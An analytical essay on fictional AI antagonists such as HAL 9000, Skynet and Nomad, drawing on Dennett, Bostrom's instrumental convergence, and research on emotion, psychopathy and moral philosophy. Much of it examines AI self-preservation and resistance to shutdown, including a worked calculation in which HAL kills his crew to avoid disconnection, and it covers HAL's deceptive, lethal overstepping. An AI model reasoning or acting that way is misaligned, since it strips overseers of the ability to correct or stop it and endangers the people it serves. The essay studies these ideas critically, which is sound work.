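HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, runs the spaceship *Discovery*, which carries two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, and three scientists in hibernation. HAL reports a fault in the ship's antenna, but the astronauts cannot find one. They shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting him, and he reads their lips through the window. He kills Poole and the three scientists, and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship.

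In the film, HAL gives Bowman two reasons, which Northern Public Radio's *When Robots Attack, Who's Responsible?* quotes. He says that the mission is too important for him to let Bowman jeopardise it, and that he knows the astronauts were planning to disconnect him, which he can't allow. He doesn't say whether he minds the disconnection for its own sake or only because of the mission. The film gives viewers little other evidence. In *The Film Director as Superstar*, the interviewer Joseph Gelmis notes that the director, Stanley Kubrick, originally had a narrator and gradually cut him out. Kubrick told Gelmis that the film has only forty minutes of dialogue in two hours and forty minutes.

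Kubrick offered a third reason in the same series of interviews, quoted in The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?* He said HAL had an "acute emotional crisis" because he could not accept evidence that he was fallible. According to Far Out Magazine's *Stanley Kubrick once explained the purpose of HAL*, Kubrick also wanted to show a world of machines with the same emotional potential as people. If this explanation is right, HAL hardly belongs with the cold reasoners, because he acts as he does when he can't bear having made a mistake.

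Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote *2001* with Kubrick, is much more explicit in his own novel version. HAL has orders to conceal the true purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole, and the concealment fills him with what "in a human being, would have been called guilt" (quoted in LitCharts). The strain makes him commit errors. According to LitCharts' chapter summary, he might have endured it if nobody had threatened to disconnect him, which to him means death. He then decides to get rid of the people causing him trouble, "without rancor—but without pity", and to finish the mission alone, as his emergency orders allow.

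In the sequel, *2010* (novel 1982, film 1984), HAL's creator, Dr. Chandra, blames the secrecy. HAL's basic purpose was to process information accurately and without concealment, and the order to hide the mission contradicted it. In the film, the order came from the White House. "HAL was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie," Chandra says there, adding that HAL became paranoid. A critical essay on Kubrick's film, *2001*, suggests that this account turned HAL back into something human and gave audiences who had lived through the 1970s an explanation they could believe.

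The secrecy can also explain the murders even if HAL isn't paranoid. An essay in Reactor interprets HAL as having no morality, only a drive to complete his mission, and points out that he no longer has to lie to the crew if they are dead. Telling them the truth would break the order to keep the secret, and continuing to lie would break the rule about accuracy. Killing them would break neither instruction, because neither mentions their lives.

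This explanation doesn't cover all of HAL's victims. Chandra says in the film of *2010* that HAL had orders to keep the secret from Bowman and Poole. The three scientists had trained separately to investigate what lay at the end of the voyage, so HAL presumably had no need to lie to them. But they could have disconnected him if they had woken up, which would explain why he killed them too. The novel's sequence of events makes the best sense of the whole story. The secrecy produces the errors, the errors lead the astronauts to consider disconnecting HAL, and he kills to prevent it. The cold reasoning that people associate with HAL explains only the last step.

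### Is HAL to blame?

In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1996) considers how a lawyer might defend HAL in court. Murder requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind, which may consist of a purpose or a belief. It doesn't require a capacity for remorse, so the unemotional Mr. Spock of *Star Trek* could be guilty of murder. Dennett thinks even the chess computer Deep Blue had simple purposes and beliefs, although it couldn't do anything wrong within a game of chess.

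In Dennett's view, a morally responsible agent must also be able to have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, and must know enough about human life to understand how its actions affect people. HAL seems to meet these conditions. He tells the astronauts that he can't rid himself of a suspicion about the mission, which shows that he observes his own thoughts and has some trouble controlling them.

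Dennett then considers the usual excuses. If HAL had something like an emotional breakdown, a court should reduce his responsibility, as it would for a human defendant. If his training amounted to brainwashing, his responsibility depends on whether he could still respond to reasons. The only sign that he couldn't is his mistake about the antenna, to which Dennett gives little weight. A heuristic computer takes short cuts, so it must sometimes be wrong, and the claim that HAL's series is incapable of error is nearly self-contradictory. Dennett quotes Alan Turing, who said in 1946 that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent.

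The most interesting excuse is duress. The law is lenient towards people who do terrible things to save their own lives, and HAL faced disconnection, which the novel describes as an unimaginable state of unconsciousness. Dennett argues that disconnecting HAL was closer to assault than murder, because Bowman moved the memory modules out of HAL's reach without smashing them. But HAL may not have known that anybody could wake him again, and his trainers may be to blame for that. Dennett also imagines HAL's lawyer asking the jurors what they would do if they believed the mission they had devoted their lives to mattered more than anything else.

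He doesn't reach a verdict. His arguments about duress would best defend HAL's killing of Poole, who had helped plan the disconnection, but they are a much weaker defense for killing the three scientists, who were asleep and had threatened nobody. The last appeal is weaker still, because a human captain who murdered his sleeping passengers because he thought the voyage mattered more would have explained his crime without excusing it. Most people would call this belief the worst thing about him. If HAL has an excuse that the captain lacks, it is that other people gave him his priorities and he may not have been able to question them.

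### What the goal leaves out

The humanoids, Colossus and VIKI are much like HAL in his last step. Each can be thought of as a planner that lists its possible actions, predicts the result of each, scores those results against its goal, and takes the action whose result scores highest. Anything the goal omits doesn't affect the score, so the planner will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in something the goal includes. If the humanoids score only injuries, they will ban carpentry forever to prevent one cut thumb, even though they have no hostility towards carpentry.

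A planner may treat people well for years because doing so serves its goal. HAL was pleasant to the crew while the mission needed them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) warns against being reassured by such behaviour. He imagines a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced more digits, but if it came to expect more digits from destroying the human species, its behaviour would change at once, even though its goal was still the same.

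Greater intelligence doesn't cure this fault, since a better planner finds more ways to sacrifice what it has no reason to keep. This assumes that a clever machine won't recognize its goal as bad and replace it. The orthogonality thesis supports that assumption by holding that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The planners in these stories are amoral in the strict sense, because they leave people's freedom out of their calculations rather than setting out to restrict it.

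### Resisting the off switch without wanting to live

Bostrom's second claim in the paper, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will often seek the same means, because those means are useful for almost any goal. He names five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. The first could explain why fictional machines with very different goals often fight to stay switched on, which readers naturally take as fear of death.

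An agent whose goal extends into the future has a reason to stay in existence, even if its designers gave it no concern for its own survival, because it can usually help the goal along later only if it still exists. Stephen Omohundro had described such tendencies as basic AI "drives". Bostrom thinks this word is misleading because it suggests an urge that the machine feels and might struggle to resist. Most people fill out their tax returns, though nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They do it because not doing it would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

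Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict" presents self-preservation as a means to a goal. Susan Calvin explains that the Machines protect themselves because humanity would suffer without them. Nothing in the story suggests that they value existence for its own sake.

Bostrom considers keeping one's goals even more basic than survival. An agent that expects its goal to change must also expect to stop working toward its current one. A program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive, as long as one with the same goal does. This explains why the humanoids stop Sledge from altering the Prime Directive. If he changed it, they would still exist, but they would no longer guard people from harm as they do now. Bostrom allows for exceptions, since an agent might adopt a new goal to make its promises believable to others, or might already have the goal of becoming, say, more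 compassionate.

Modest goals aren't necessarily safe either. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it has made 32 or that they all meet the specifications, so it checks. Each further check makes it very slightly more certain. If checking has no drawback under the machine's goal, and no other action would serve that goal better, it will go on acquiring resources and checking for ever.

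The watchbirds also resist, but for a different reason. When an engineer tries to switch one off, it knocks him unconscious, and Gelsen protests that the birds have no sense of self-preservation. He is right, but they have classed themselves as living organisms, so they regard switching one off as a murder they must prevent. If they were convinced that they were not alive, they would let the engineers switch them off. A machine of Bostrom's kind would still resist, because it couldn't stop any murders once it was switched off.

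HAL seems to resist disconnection both because he fears for himself and because he wants to complete the mission. The novel's passage about unimaginable unconsciousness reads like fear, while the first reason he gives Bowman at the pod bay door is the mission. In *2010*, HAL agrees to his own destruction once Chandra tells him the truth, that the crew can escape only if he stays behind. Survival clearly isn't what matters most to him by then, although his affection for Chandra may explain this as well as any calculation does.

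### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that HAL's mission has a 0.5 probability of success if he accepts disconnection and a 0.9 probability if he kills the crew and carries on alone. If he cares only about the mission, he chooses the option more likely to succeed, so he kills the crew. He would do the same if killing them raised the probability only from 0.5 to 0.501. The calculation gives no weight to his own survival.

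Now give the deaths a cost, C, measured on the same scale. Killing the crew scores 0.9 − C, and accepting disconnection still scores 0.5. He accepts disconnection only if

0.9 − C < 0.5, so C > 0.4

| Cost of the deaths (C) | Score for accepting disconnection | Score for killing the crew | What HAL does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Kills |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Kills |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
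| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Accepts disconnection |

With C at 0.3, HAL gives some weight to the crew's lives but kills them anyway. His designers could truthfully tell the public that they had taught him to value human life, but they would also need to disclose that he valued the whole crew at less than a third of one successful mission.

The figure of 0.9 also assumes that HAL is working properly, although the astronauts want to disconnect him precisely because they think he isn't. Let q be the probability, in HAL's own opinion, that he is faulty, and suppose that a faulty HAL running the ship alone would succeed with a probability of only 0.1. Leaving out the cost of the deaths again, the score for killing the crew becomes

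0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q = 0.9 − 0.8q

This falls below 0.5 once q is more than 0.5. If HAL thought he was more likely than not to be faulty, he would accept disconnection for the sake of the mission, even if he cared nothing for the crew. But he believes that computers of his series don't make errors, so for him q is close to zero. Kubrick's explanation and the mission explanation are therefore more compatible than they first appear, since HAL's refusal to believe that he could be wrong is what makes killing the crew look like good planning. Relying on a machine's doubts about itself would be a fragile safeguard, though, because a HAL who really was in perfect order, and had good evidence of it, would still kill the crew.

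### What the illustration leaves out

This HAL has only two choices. A real planner would have many, and might find one that was better for the mission and hurt nobody, such as telling the astronauts the secret and asking for their help. If that plan gave the mission a 0.95 probability of success, HAL would choose it even with C at zero. The crew would then survive only because the best plan for the mission happened not to harm them.

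More importantly, a machine does not have to maximise a single score. A designer could give it a rule that removes every plan that involves killing before it compares the rest. The machine then could not choose to kill, however much the killing would help the mission. The rule would still need a definition of killing, and the watchbirds show how badly such a definition can fail, but the designer would no longer have to guess the right value for C.

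A designer could also tell the machine to stop at "good enough". This would solve the problem in Bostrom's paperclip example, which depends on the machine being a maximiser. A machine that needed to be only 99 per cent sure of its count would soon stop. The same instruction would do less to protect HAL's crew. If a 0.5 probability of success is good enough, accepting disconnection and killing the crew both meet the threshold, and the machine has no reason to choose one over the other.

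Large language models are even less like the planner in the illustration. Developers train them to predict text and then adjust their behaviour, partly by rewarding some answers over others. The rewards shape what the model tends to do, but this does not mean that it pursues reward or looks up a score for each possible plan before acting. It may instead have acquired several conflicting tendencies, such as finishing the task, pleasing the user and refusing to hurt people, and the strongest may depend on the wording of the request. Such a system would resemble Speedy, with his competing potentials, more than HAL.

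That makes the extreme cases less likely, but a system can still have a reason to resist disconnection without maximising anything. It needs only to plan for some later result and to notice that it can't bring that result about while switched off. Researchers have therefore had good reason to test whether real models resist replacement, even if none of those models has a single final goal.

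## Does a machine without feelings have to be cruel?

HAL and VIKI kill because their goals give human life too little weight. Other stories give a simpler explanation, that the machine does things that would sicken a person because it has no feelings. This idea comes easily because people in surveys tend to say that robots can think to some degree but can hardly feel.

A cruel person may enjoy hurting others or just not mind it. A machine with no feelings can't enjoy anything, so it could be cruel only in the second way.

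### Dick's androids and the empathy test

In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, the bounty hunter Rick Deckard has to kill androids who have escaped from Mars and are passing as human. They are flesh and blood, and the newest type is cleverer than many people, so an intelligence test won't expose them. Deckard uses the Voigt-Kampff test, in which he describes situations to a suspect, mostly involving harm to animals, while instruments record blushing and tiny changes in the eye muscles, reactions that are too quick to fake. The spoken answers hardly matter, because an android can learn what it ought to say. When Deckard tells Rachael Rosen that his briefcase is made of human babies' skin, the needles jump, but a moment later than they would for a human.

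Deckard's superior warns him that some psychiatric patients with blunted feelings would fail the test too, so a bounty hunter who relied on it might kill a human being. A cruel person can also pass. Phil Resch, another bounty hunter, takes the test and proves to be human, although he enjoys killing androids so much that it appals Deckard.

In one scene, cruelty does seem to result from a lack of feeling. John Isidore, a lonely man who shelters three of the androids, finds a live spider at a time when most animals have died out. An android named Pris wonders why it needs eight legs and cuts off four to see if it can still walk. She has nothing against the spider, but she is curious and feels nothing that would stop her. Elsewhere, the androids don't seem cold. Rachael pushes Deckard's goat off a roof, apparently out of spite, and Roy Baty cries out in anguish when Deckard shoots his wife.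 The critic Jill Galvan points out that the fugitive android has murdered its master to assert its liberty. If a human slave did that, few readers would blame a lack of empathy.

Dick explained what he meant by "android" in a speech, *The Android and The Human* (1972), where he applied the word mainly to people. A person becomes an android, in this sense, by letting others use him as a means to their ends. He feels little, does as he is told, and can't make exceptions. Dick thought this inability to make exceptions might be "the essence of it". His example was a pigeon that inspected parts on an assembly line and got a grain of corn for each faulty one it rejected. He thought a human in the pigeon's place would sometimes reject a good part out of hunger or boredom, but an android would starve before doing so.

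This android isn't cruel to anybody. If anything, it is too honest, and it has more in common with Asimov's literal-minded robots than with Pris and her scissors. The fugitives in the novel don't fit the speech either. In it, Dick advises free people living under tyranny to lie, evade and forge documents, which is exactly how the escaped androids live. Three years later, in *Man, Android and Machine* (1975), he wrote of "fierce cold things" that pass themselves off as human, though fierceness is an odd quality in something without feelings. *Victimized Victimizers* (Barlow, 1991) observes that Dick looked for a clear line between android and human but only confused the two. According to Reason's *Jesse Walker on Philip K. Dick's Androids*, Dick's real worry was that people might become mechanisms.

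### Ash, Skynet and an artificial judge

Ash, the science officer in *Alien* (1979), breaks quarantine to let an infected crewman back on board. Ripley later discovers that Ash has secret orders to bring the alien back for study and that the crew are expendable. He attacks her, and only then do his crewmates learn that he is an android. Before they destroy him, Ash says he admires the creature because it has no conscience or remorse.

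Ash, the android in *Alien* (1979), is cold, but human executives wrote the orders he follows, and presumably they had feelings. In the sequel, *Aliens* (1986), the android Bishop risks himself to save the survivors. He explains that Ash's model was always a bit twitchy and that he himself cannot harm a person or let one come to harm, a rule close to Asimov's First Law. Bishop's makers gave him a different rule from Ash's, but the films give little reason to think that he feels more than Ash did.

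In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, warns Sarah Connor that the machine hunting her feels no pity, remorse or fear. This explains why pleading won't work, but not why the machine is trying to kill her. It is following an order from Skynet, a military computer, to prevent the birth of her son, the future leader of the human resistance. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a machine of the same model has orders to protect the son. The boy makes it promise not to kill anyone, and after that it shoots guards and policemen in the legs. It tells him that it understands why people cry but can never cry itself. The second machine is about as unfeeling as the first, but it behaves far better because it has different orders.

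Skynet's stated motive is self-defence. When it became self-aware, its operators panicked and tried to switch it off. It then fired nuclear missiles at Russia, expecting the Russian reply to destroy its enemies at home, and three billion people died. Most people who accept a right of self-defence limit it to proportionate force, and Skynet far exceeds that limit. A lack of feeling might explain why the deaths didn't deter it. But the attack itself could equally have come from fear, or from instrumental convergence, since almost any goal would give Skynet a reason to stay switched on.

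The film *Mercy* (2026) is set in Los Angeles in 2029, where AI judges try people accused of violent crimes. Chris Raven, a detective who has strongly supported the court, is strapped to a chair and accused of murdering his wife. The court puts the probability of his guilt at 97.5 per cent. He has ninety minutes to bring it down to 92 per cent, or the chair will kill him.

The judge, Maddox, isn't the villain, though she sounds like another cold machine. She gives Raven access to all the cameras and records he needs, acquits him when the evidence clears him, and later helps him stop the real killer. The court's first execution seems to have killed an innocent man, but only because Raven's police partner, wanting to prove that the new system worked, hid the evidence for the man's alibi.

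The cruelty in this court comes mostly from its rules. If Maddox's percentages are accurate, about eight in every hundred defendants who score just above 92 per cent are innocent, and the court kills them all. AI judges may not take a human life, so the designers put the chair on a timer that Maddox doesn't control. The falling weight in "Little Lost Robot" works in much the same way. Giving Maddox compassion would save nobody unless she could also overrule the threshold.

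### Spock, Data and Lore

*Star Trek* has the most familiar counterexamples. Spock, first officer of the starship *Enterprise* in the original series (1966–69), is half human and half Vulcan, and Vulcans live by logic. In *The Wrath of Khan* (1982), he reasons that the needs of the many outweigh the needs of the few, and he dies after entering a chamber full of radiation to repair the ship's engines. He sacrifices himself on nearly the same argument that VIKI uses to justify locking everybody indoors. But he is an imperfect test case, because Vulcans have strong feelings that they have learned to control.

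Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–94), is an example of a machine without feelings that isn't cruel. His maker, Noonien Soong, built him without emotions, yet he is loyal, truthful and gentle with his cat. Soong had earlier built Lore, a nearly identical android with emotions, who is vain and resentful and helped an alien creature wipe out the colony where he was made. In "Descent" (1993), Lore makes Data feel anger and switches off his ethical program. Data then begins an experiment that could kill his best friend. The crew restart the ethical program, which is enough to stop him.

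The *Alien* films later used a similar pair. David, who first appears in *Prometheus* (2012), is obsessed with creating life and experiments on living things, including people. Walter, a later model designed to be less human, protects his crew.

Data shows that audiences can imagine a decent being without feelings and see no contradiction, provided that he really has none. He tells a friend that he gets used to certain people and misses them when they are absent. Someone who thinks decency requires feeling could reply that this is a feeling, whatever Data calls it. Even if he has no feelings, he doesn't prove that anyone could build such a machine, because scriptwriters can make an android as good as they like.

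### The straw Vulcan

Critics of characters like Spock complain about the "straw Vulcan", a supposedly logical character written to reason badly so that feeling looks better than logic. The writer Julia Galef popularised the label in a 2011 talk. One of the clearest cases is the Star Trek episode "The Galileo Seven" (1967), in which Spock's shuttle crashes on a planet inhabited by huge creatures armed with spears. He calculates that a show of force will frighten them away, but it angers them and they attack. Spock protests that he isn't responsible for their unpredictability, and the ship's doctor, McCoy, retorts that anyone with feeling could have predicted their reaction.

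McCoy is right that the attack was predictable, but Spock could have predicted it without relying on feeling. He had worked among humans for years and had plenty of evidence that threatened creatures often fight. He reasoned poorly when he ignored that evidence and assumed the creatures would be as logical as he was. At the end of the episode, he burns the last of the shuttle's fuel as a flare, in the faint hope that the *Enterprise* will see it. When his captain teases him for a human act of desperation, Spock replies, correctly, that it was logical because every other choice meant certain death.

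The criticism shows that a calm reasoner need not be foolish, but reasoning well doesn't make him kind. Better reasoning would only make a Terminator, for example, harder to escape.

### Patients with damaged emotions

Some of the human evidence comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the lower front of the brain. People need it for normal emotions, especially social ones such as guilt and embarrassment. The damage usually leaves intelligence intact, but patients often manage their lives badly.

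Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, tested patients of this kind with a gambling game. The player draws cards from four decks without knowing in advance which decks are worse. Every card wins some play money, but some also carry a penalty.

| Decks | Won on each card | Won on ten cards | Penalties in ten cards | Overall result |
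|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bad decks | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250 | Lose $250 |
| Two good decks | $50 | $500 | $250 | Gain $250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to the good decks, while the patients kept returning to the bad ones. A follow-up, *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996), measured how much 7 patients and 12 healthy people sweated as they played. Both groups reacted to wins and losses, but with practice only the healthy players began to sweat slightly before they drew from a bad deck.

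Antonio Damasio, one of the researchers, explains this with his somatic marker hypothesis. Past losses leave people with a bodily feeling of warning, which steers them away from a bad choice before they have fully worked out what is wrong with it. Without the warning, a patient may see the consequences coming and still go ahead. Another possible explanation is that the patients were greedy for big wins. *Characterization of the decision-making deficit of patients with ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions* (2000) tested this with a version of the game in which the good decks had large immediate penalties and even larger later gains. The patients again preferred the bad decks, so a general neglect of the future fits the results better than greed.

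The patients' decisions got worse when their emotions were damaged, which makes it harder to believe that a mind without feelings would reason brilliantly. But these results don't show that a machine would have the same problem. A short program could keep a running average for each deck, find that the bad decks lose $25 a card and the good ones gain $25, and switch to the good ones. Its programmer would have to give it the goal of winning money, but it would not need a bodily warning.

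The gambling game has no victims, so it is weak evidence about cruelty. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) reports how six patients with the same kind of damage responded to moral dilemmas. In one of them, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. The patients were more willing than other people to push him. They gave ordinary answers when the harm was less personal, as when someone flips a switch to send the trolley towards one person instead of five, and when harming somebody would benefit only the person who did it.

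Callous people should also have been readier to approve of selfish harm, but the patients approved of more harm only where it saved more lives. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good they do, would call many of those answers correct. Caltech's *Certain Types of Brain Damage Can Improve Utilitarian Moral Judgments, Research Shows* has the word "improve" in its title. Whether these patients' moral judgement was damaged therefore depends partly on which moral theory is true.

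The same answer can also come from different motives. Someone might push the man because he cares a great deal about the five, or because killing the man bothers him less than it bothers other people. Brain-imaging research in *Cold or calculating?* (Wiech, Kahane and colleagues, 2013) favours the second explanation. By contrast, *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, refused to harm the one person more often than healthy people did and showed stronger emotional arousal.

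These studies are fairly good evidence that feelings help stop people from hurting others with their own hands. Later research on patients with frontal injuries and dementia supports this, according to *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*. None of this research shows that people without this restraint seek out victims. According to IEET, a technology think tank, Damasio and his colleagues themselves warned that nobody could predict real behaviour from a few patients' answers to imaginary cases.

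Feelings may matter more while a person is learning right from wrong. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults whose brains were damaged before they were 16 months old. Like patients injured as adults, they had normal basic intelligence and behaved very badly towards others. Unlike those patients, they also reasoned poorly about moral questions, perhaps because they had never learned the rules. Two cases are weak evidence, and even if the explanation is right, it applies to children, who learn partly from other people's distress and from punishment. A machine might learn the same rules from books.

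### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Ash's closest human counterparts seem to be psychopaths, who have shallow emotions, little guilt or empathy, and often a long record of harming people. Some psychologists have argued that psychopaths can't grasp morality because they lack the feelings that teach it. In earlier experiments, psychopathic adults treated wearing pyjamas to a restaurant and hitting the waiter as equally forbidden. Most people think hitting the waiter is morally wrong, whereas wearing pyjamas just breaks a convention.

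In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) put 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders, all patients at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre, and to 35 men with no convictions. In a separate stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic group. But all three groups gave very similar answers to the dilemmas and scored about the same on a questionnaire that asked, for example, how important it is to keep a promise or not to steal.

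With only 14 psychopathic offenders, the study could easily have missed a real difference. On 8 of the 11 dilemmas in which harming one person would help others, the psychopathic group said yes more often than the men without convictions, and on four of them the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. The question was also "Would you do it?", which isn't quite the same as "Would it be right?" *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* separated the two questions in a study of 102 students. Those with more psychopathic traits differed in what they said they would do, but not in what they judged acceptable.

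*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni et al., 2012) revisited the pyjamas problem with 109 prisoners. In the earlier experiments, a prisoner could look good by calling every act very wrong. This time the researchers told the prisoners that exactly half of the acts were morally wrong and the rest broke only a convention, so they had to tell the two kinds apart. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how accurately he sorted the acts.

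In *Psychopaths and blame*, Neil Levy (2014) objects that telling the prisoners how many acts belonged in each group made the task easier. Intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers, though prisoners who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy scale did worse. Levy suggests that a clever prisoner can learn the pattern in how other people use moral words. A machine could presumably do the same, and would then sort the acts correctly without being bothered by any of them.

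Later results are mixed. *Rational, emotional, or both?* also found no link between offenders' total psychopathy scores and their moral decisions, although different parts of the scale were linked to those decisions in opposing ways. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathic traits affect some judgements about causing fear or harm. An online experiment in *Beyond Trolleyology* suggests that people with these traits differ from others both in what they think society condemns and in what they personally condemn. Many psychopaths seem to know that ordinary crimes are wrong, but researchers still dispute whether they understand this as fully as other people do.

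The research therefore supports the distinction between knowing what is right and caring about it, and a machine might well have only the knowledge. It is much weaker evidence that a lack of feeling causes violence. Lacking empathy is not enough to make something violent, since a pocket calculator has none and hurts no one. Psychopaths also want things, which gives them reasons to hurt people, and many of them are impulsive.

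People with ordinary emotional reactions also commit terrible crimes. Cima and colleagues report that 35 per cent of the non-psychopathic offenders at the centre they studied were there for murder, against 29 per cent of the psychopathic offenders. Courts and doctors had selected everybody at the centre, so these figures can't show whether psychopaths are more likely to kill than other people.

### Feeling and concern

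Sentimentalists hold that moral concern rests on feeling. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that we can learn everything that happened in a murder by reason, but that our disapproval comes from a feeling we have when we consider it. Moral rationalists disagree, because they think we can recognise moral requirements by reason alone. Modern sentimentalists such as Shaun Nichols and Jesse Prinz appeal to psychology experiments showing that changing people's feelings can change their moral verdicts. In one experiment that Cima and colleagues cite, hypnotists taught people to feel disgust at a neutral word, and those people then condemned acts more severely. Cima and colleagues reply that emotion may only make a judgement stronger or weaker after some other process has decided whether the act is wrong.

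If the sentimentalists are right, an unfeeling machine can repeat moral verdicts but can't hold them. It would be amoral, but it would also lack hatred, envy, greed and wounded pride, which motivate much human cruelty and nearly all of Lore's.

The psychologist Paul Bloom goes further in *Against Empathy* (2016), arguing that feeling other people's pain is a bad guide to helping them. He compares empathy to a spotlight, which picks out one person and leaves everybody else in the dark. In an experiment he describes, people heard about a sick girl named Sheri who was waiting for treatment. Those asked to imagine her feelings were much more likely to move her ahead of children who needed the treatment more. Empathy with victims can also make people eager to hurt whoever they blame. A research review that Bloom cites found that differences in empathy explain only about one per cent of the differences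 in aggression.

Bloom wants people to rely on reasoning and on compassion, by which he means caring about others without sharing their pain. Compassion is cooler than empathy, but a sentimentalist could accept all his examples and point out that it is still a feeling. His argument shows that a good agent needn't suffer along with everybody it helps, and such shared suffering is all that Deckard's test measures. But the argument doesn't show that a being with no feelings could be good.

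The remaining disagreement is over whether anything without feelings could count as caring. Suppose a machine gives people's welfare heavy weight in every choice, as Data appears to. A sentimentalist may deny that this is moral concern, since nothing matters to the machine the way a friend's pain matters to a person. The sentimentalist may be right, but the people around the machine would be as safe as if it did care, as long as it gave their welfare enough weight and understood what was good for them.

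A lack of feeling is a poor explanation for a machine's cruelty. Compassion keeps people from doing some harm, and those who lose it may do things the rest of us can't bring ourselves to do. But a machine without feelings still needs a reason to hurt anyone, and in these stories that reason usually comes from its orders or its goal. Ash, the android in *Alien*, would have been harmless if his employers had told him to bring the crew home.

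## Can a perfectly rational mind be indifferent to morality?

In some stories, more reasoning is enough to stop a dangerous machine. In the *Star Trek* episode "The Changeling" (1967), the *Enterprise* meets Nomad, a space probe that left Earth to look for new life. An accident merged it with an alien probe that sterilised soil samples, and it now searches for life and destroys whatever is imperfect, including the four billion inhabitants of one solar system. It spares Captain Kirk only because it mistakes him for the scientist who built it. Kirk eventually points out that this mistake makes Nomad imperfect, so its own rule requires it to destroy itself. It starts to break down, and the crew beam it into space just before it explodes.

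In the Star Trek episode "The Changeling," Kirk defeats the probe Nomad without mentioning the four billion people it has killed. He convinces Nomad that it has made mistakes but does not change its goal of destroying imperfect things, so a Nomad that had never made a mistake would have gone on killing. The episode assumes that a logical machine must apply its standard to itself as soon as it sees that the standard fits. Doing so is consistent, but it serves Nomad's goal poorly, because Nomad could destroy more imperfect things if it destroyed itself last.

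In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into an American military computer and starts what he thinks is a game, but the computer tries to launch real missiles. To stop it, he makes it play noughts and crosses against itself, a game that always ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The computer then simulates all its plans for nuclear war, finds that none produces a winner, and gives up, remarking that the only winning move is not to play. It has learned that it cannot win by going to war, not that war is wrong. Nothing in the film suggests that it would have held back if one of its simulations had produced a winner.

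In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, the American military builds the computer Golem for strategic planning, but Golem refuses the work. It lectures scientists on human evolution instead, and eventually stops talking to them. Lem assumes that a sufficiently intelligent mind can examine the purposes its makers gave it and drop them. He doesn't assume that it will then become kind, since Golem won't help people kill each other but shows little interest in looking after them either.

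Many people seem to expect an intelligent machine to be more moral than Golem. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports experiments in which people inferred moral competence, and even moral motivation, from a machine's intelligence. Philosophers have long disputed whether reason can supply such motivation, and the two main sides go back to David Hume and Immanuel Kant.

### Hume, Kant and Korsgaard

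Hume thought that reason can tell us how to get what we want but not what to want. He wrote in 1739 that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Reason discovers truths, either about logic and mathematics or about what causes what.
2. A truth moves somebody to act only if it bears on something they already want.
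3. So reason alone cannot give anyone a final goal.
4. A want makes no claim about the world, so it cannot be false, and reason can fault it only when it rests on a false belief.
5. So somebody who reasons perfectly might want anything at all, and might care nothing for morality.

Step 4 has a strange consequence, which Derek Parfit illustrated with an imaginary man whom Bostrom also discusses. The man cares about pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday, even though he knows that when Tuesday comes he will mind it as much as anybody. He has no false beliefs, so Hume's argument implies that there is nothing wrong with his reasoning. Parfit thought the preference was irrational. Anyone who agrees with Parfit accepts that a desire can be irrational even without false beliefs, which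 makes it at least possible that a desire can be irrational because it is cruel.

Moral rationalists think it can, because they regard moral requirements as requirements of reason. Kant's version depends on the idea that a reason is never private:

1. A rational agent acts for reasons, so each of its acts follows some principle, such as "when I need money, I will borrow it and falsely promise to pay it back".
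2. If a reason justifies my act, it would also justify the same act by anyone else in my position.
3. So a rational agent can act only on principles that it could will everybody to follow.
4. If everybody who was short of money made false promises, nobody would believe them, and the promises would bring in no money.
5. So the borrower cannot will his principle for all, and he acts irrationally if he follows it.

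Christine Korsgaard, a modern Kantian, wanted an argument that would also reach someone who doubts that they have to care about others. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues along these lines:

1. A reflective mind can stand back from a desire and ask whether it is a good reason to act.
2. To answer, it relies on some idea of who it is, such as a parent or a scientist.
3. It could give up any one of these roles, but it would still be a being that needs reasons, and so needs some role or other.
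4. If it takes any of its reasons seriously, it must therefore value being that kind of creature.
5. Other people are that kind of creature too, and people can share reasons, so it must value them as well.

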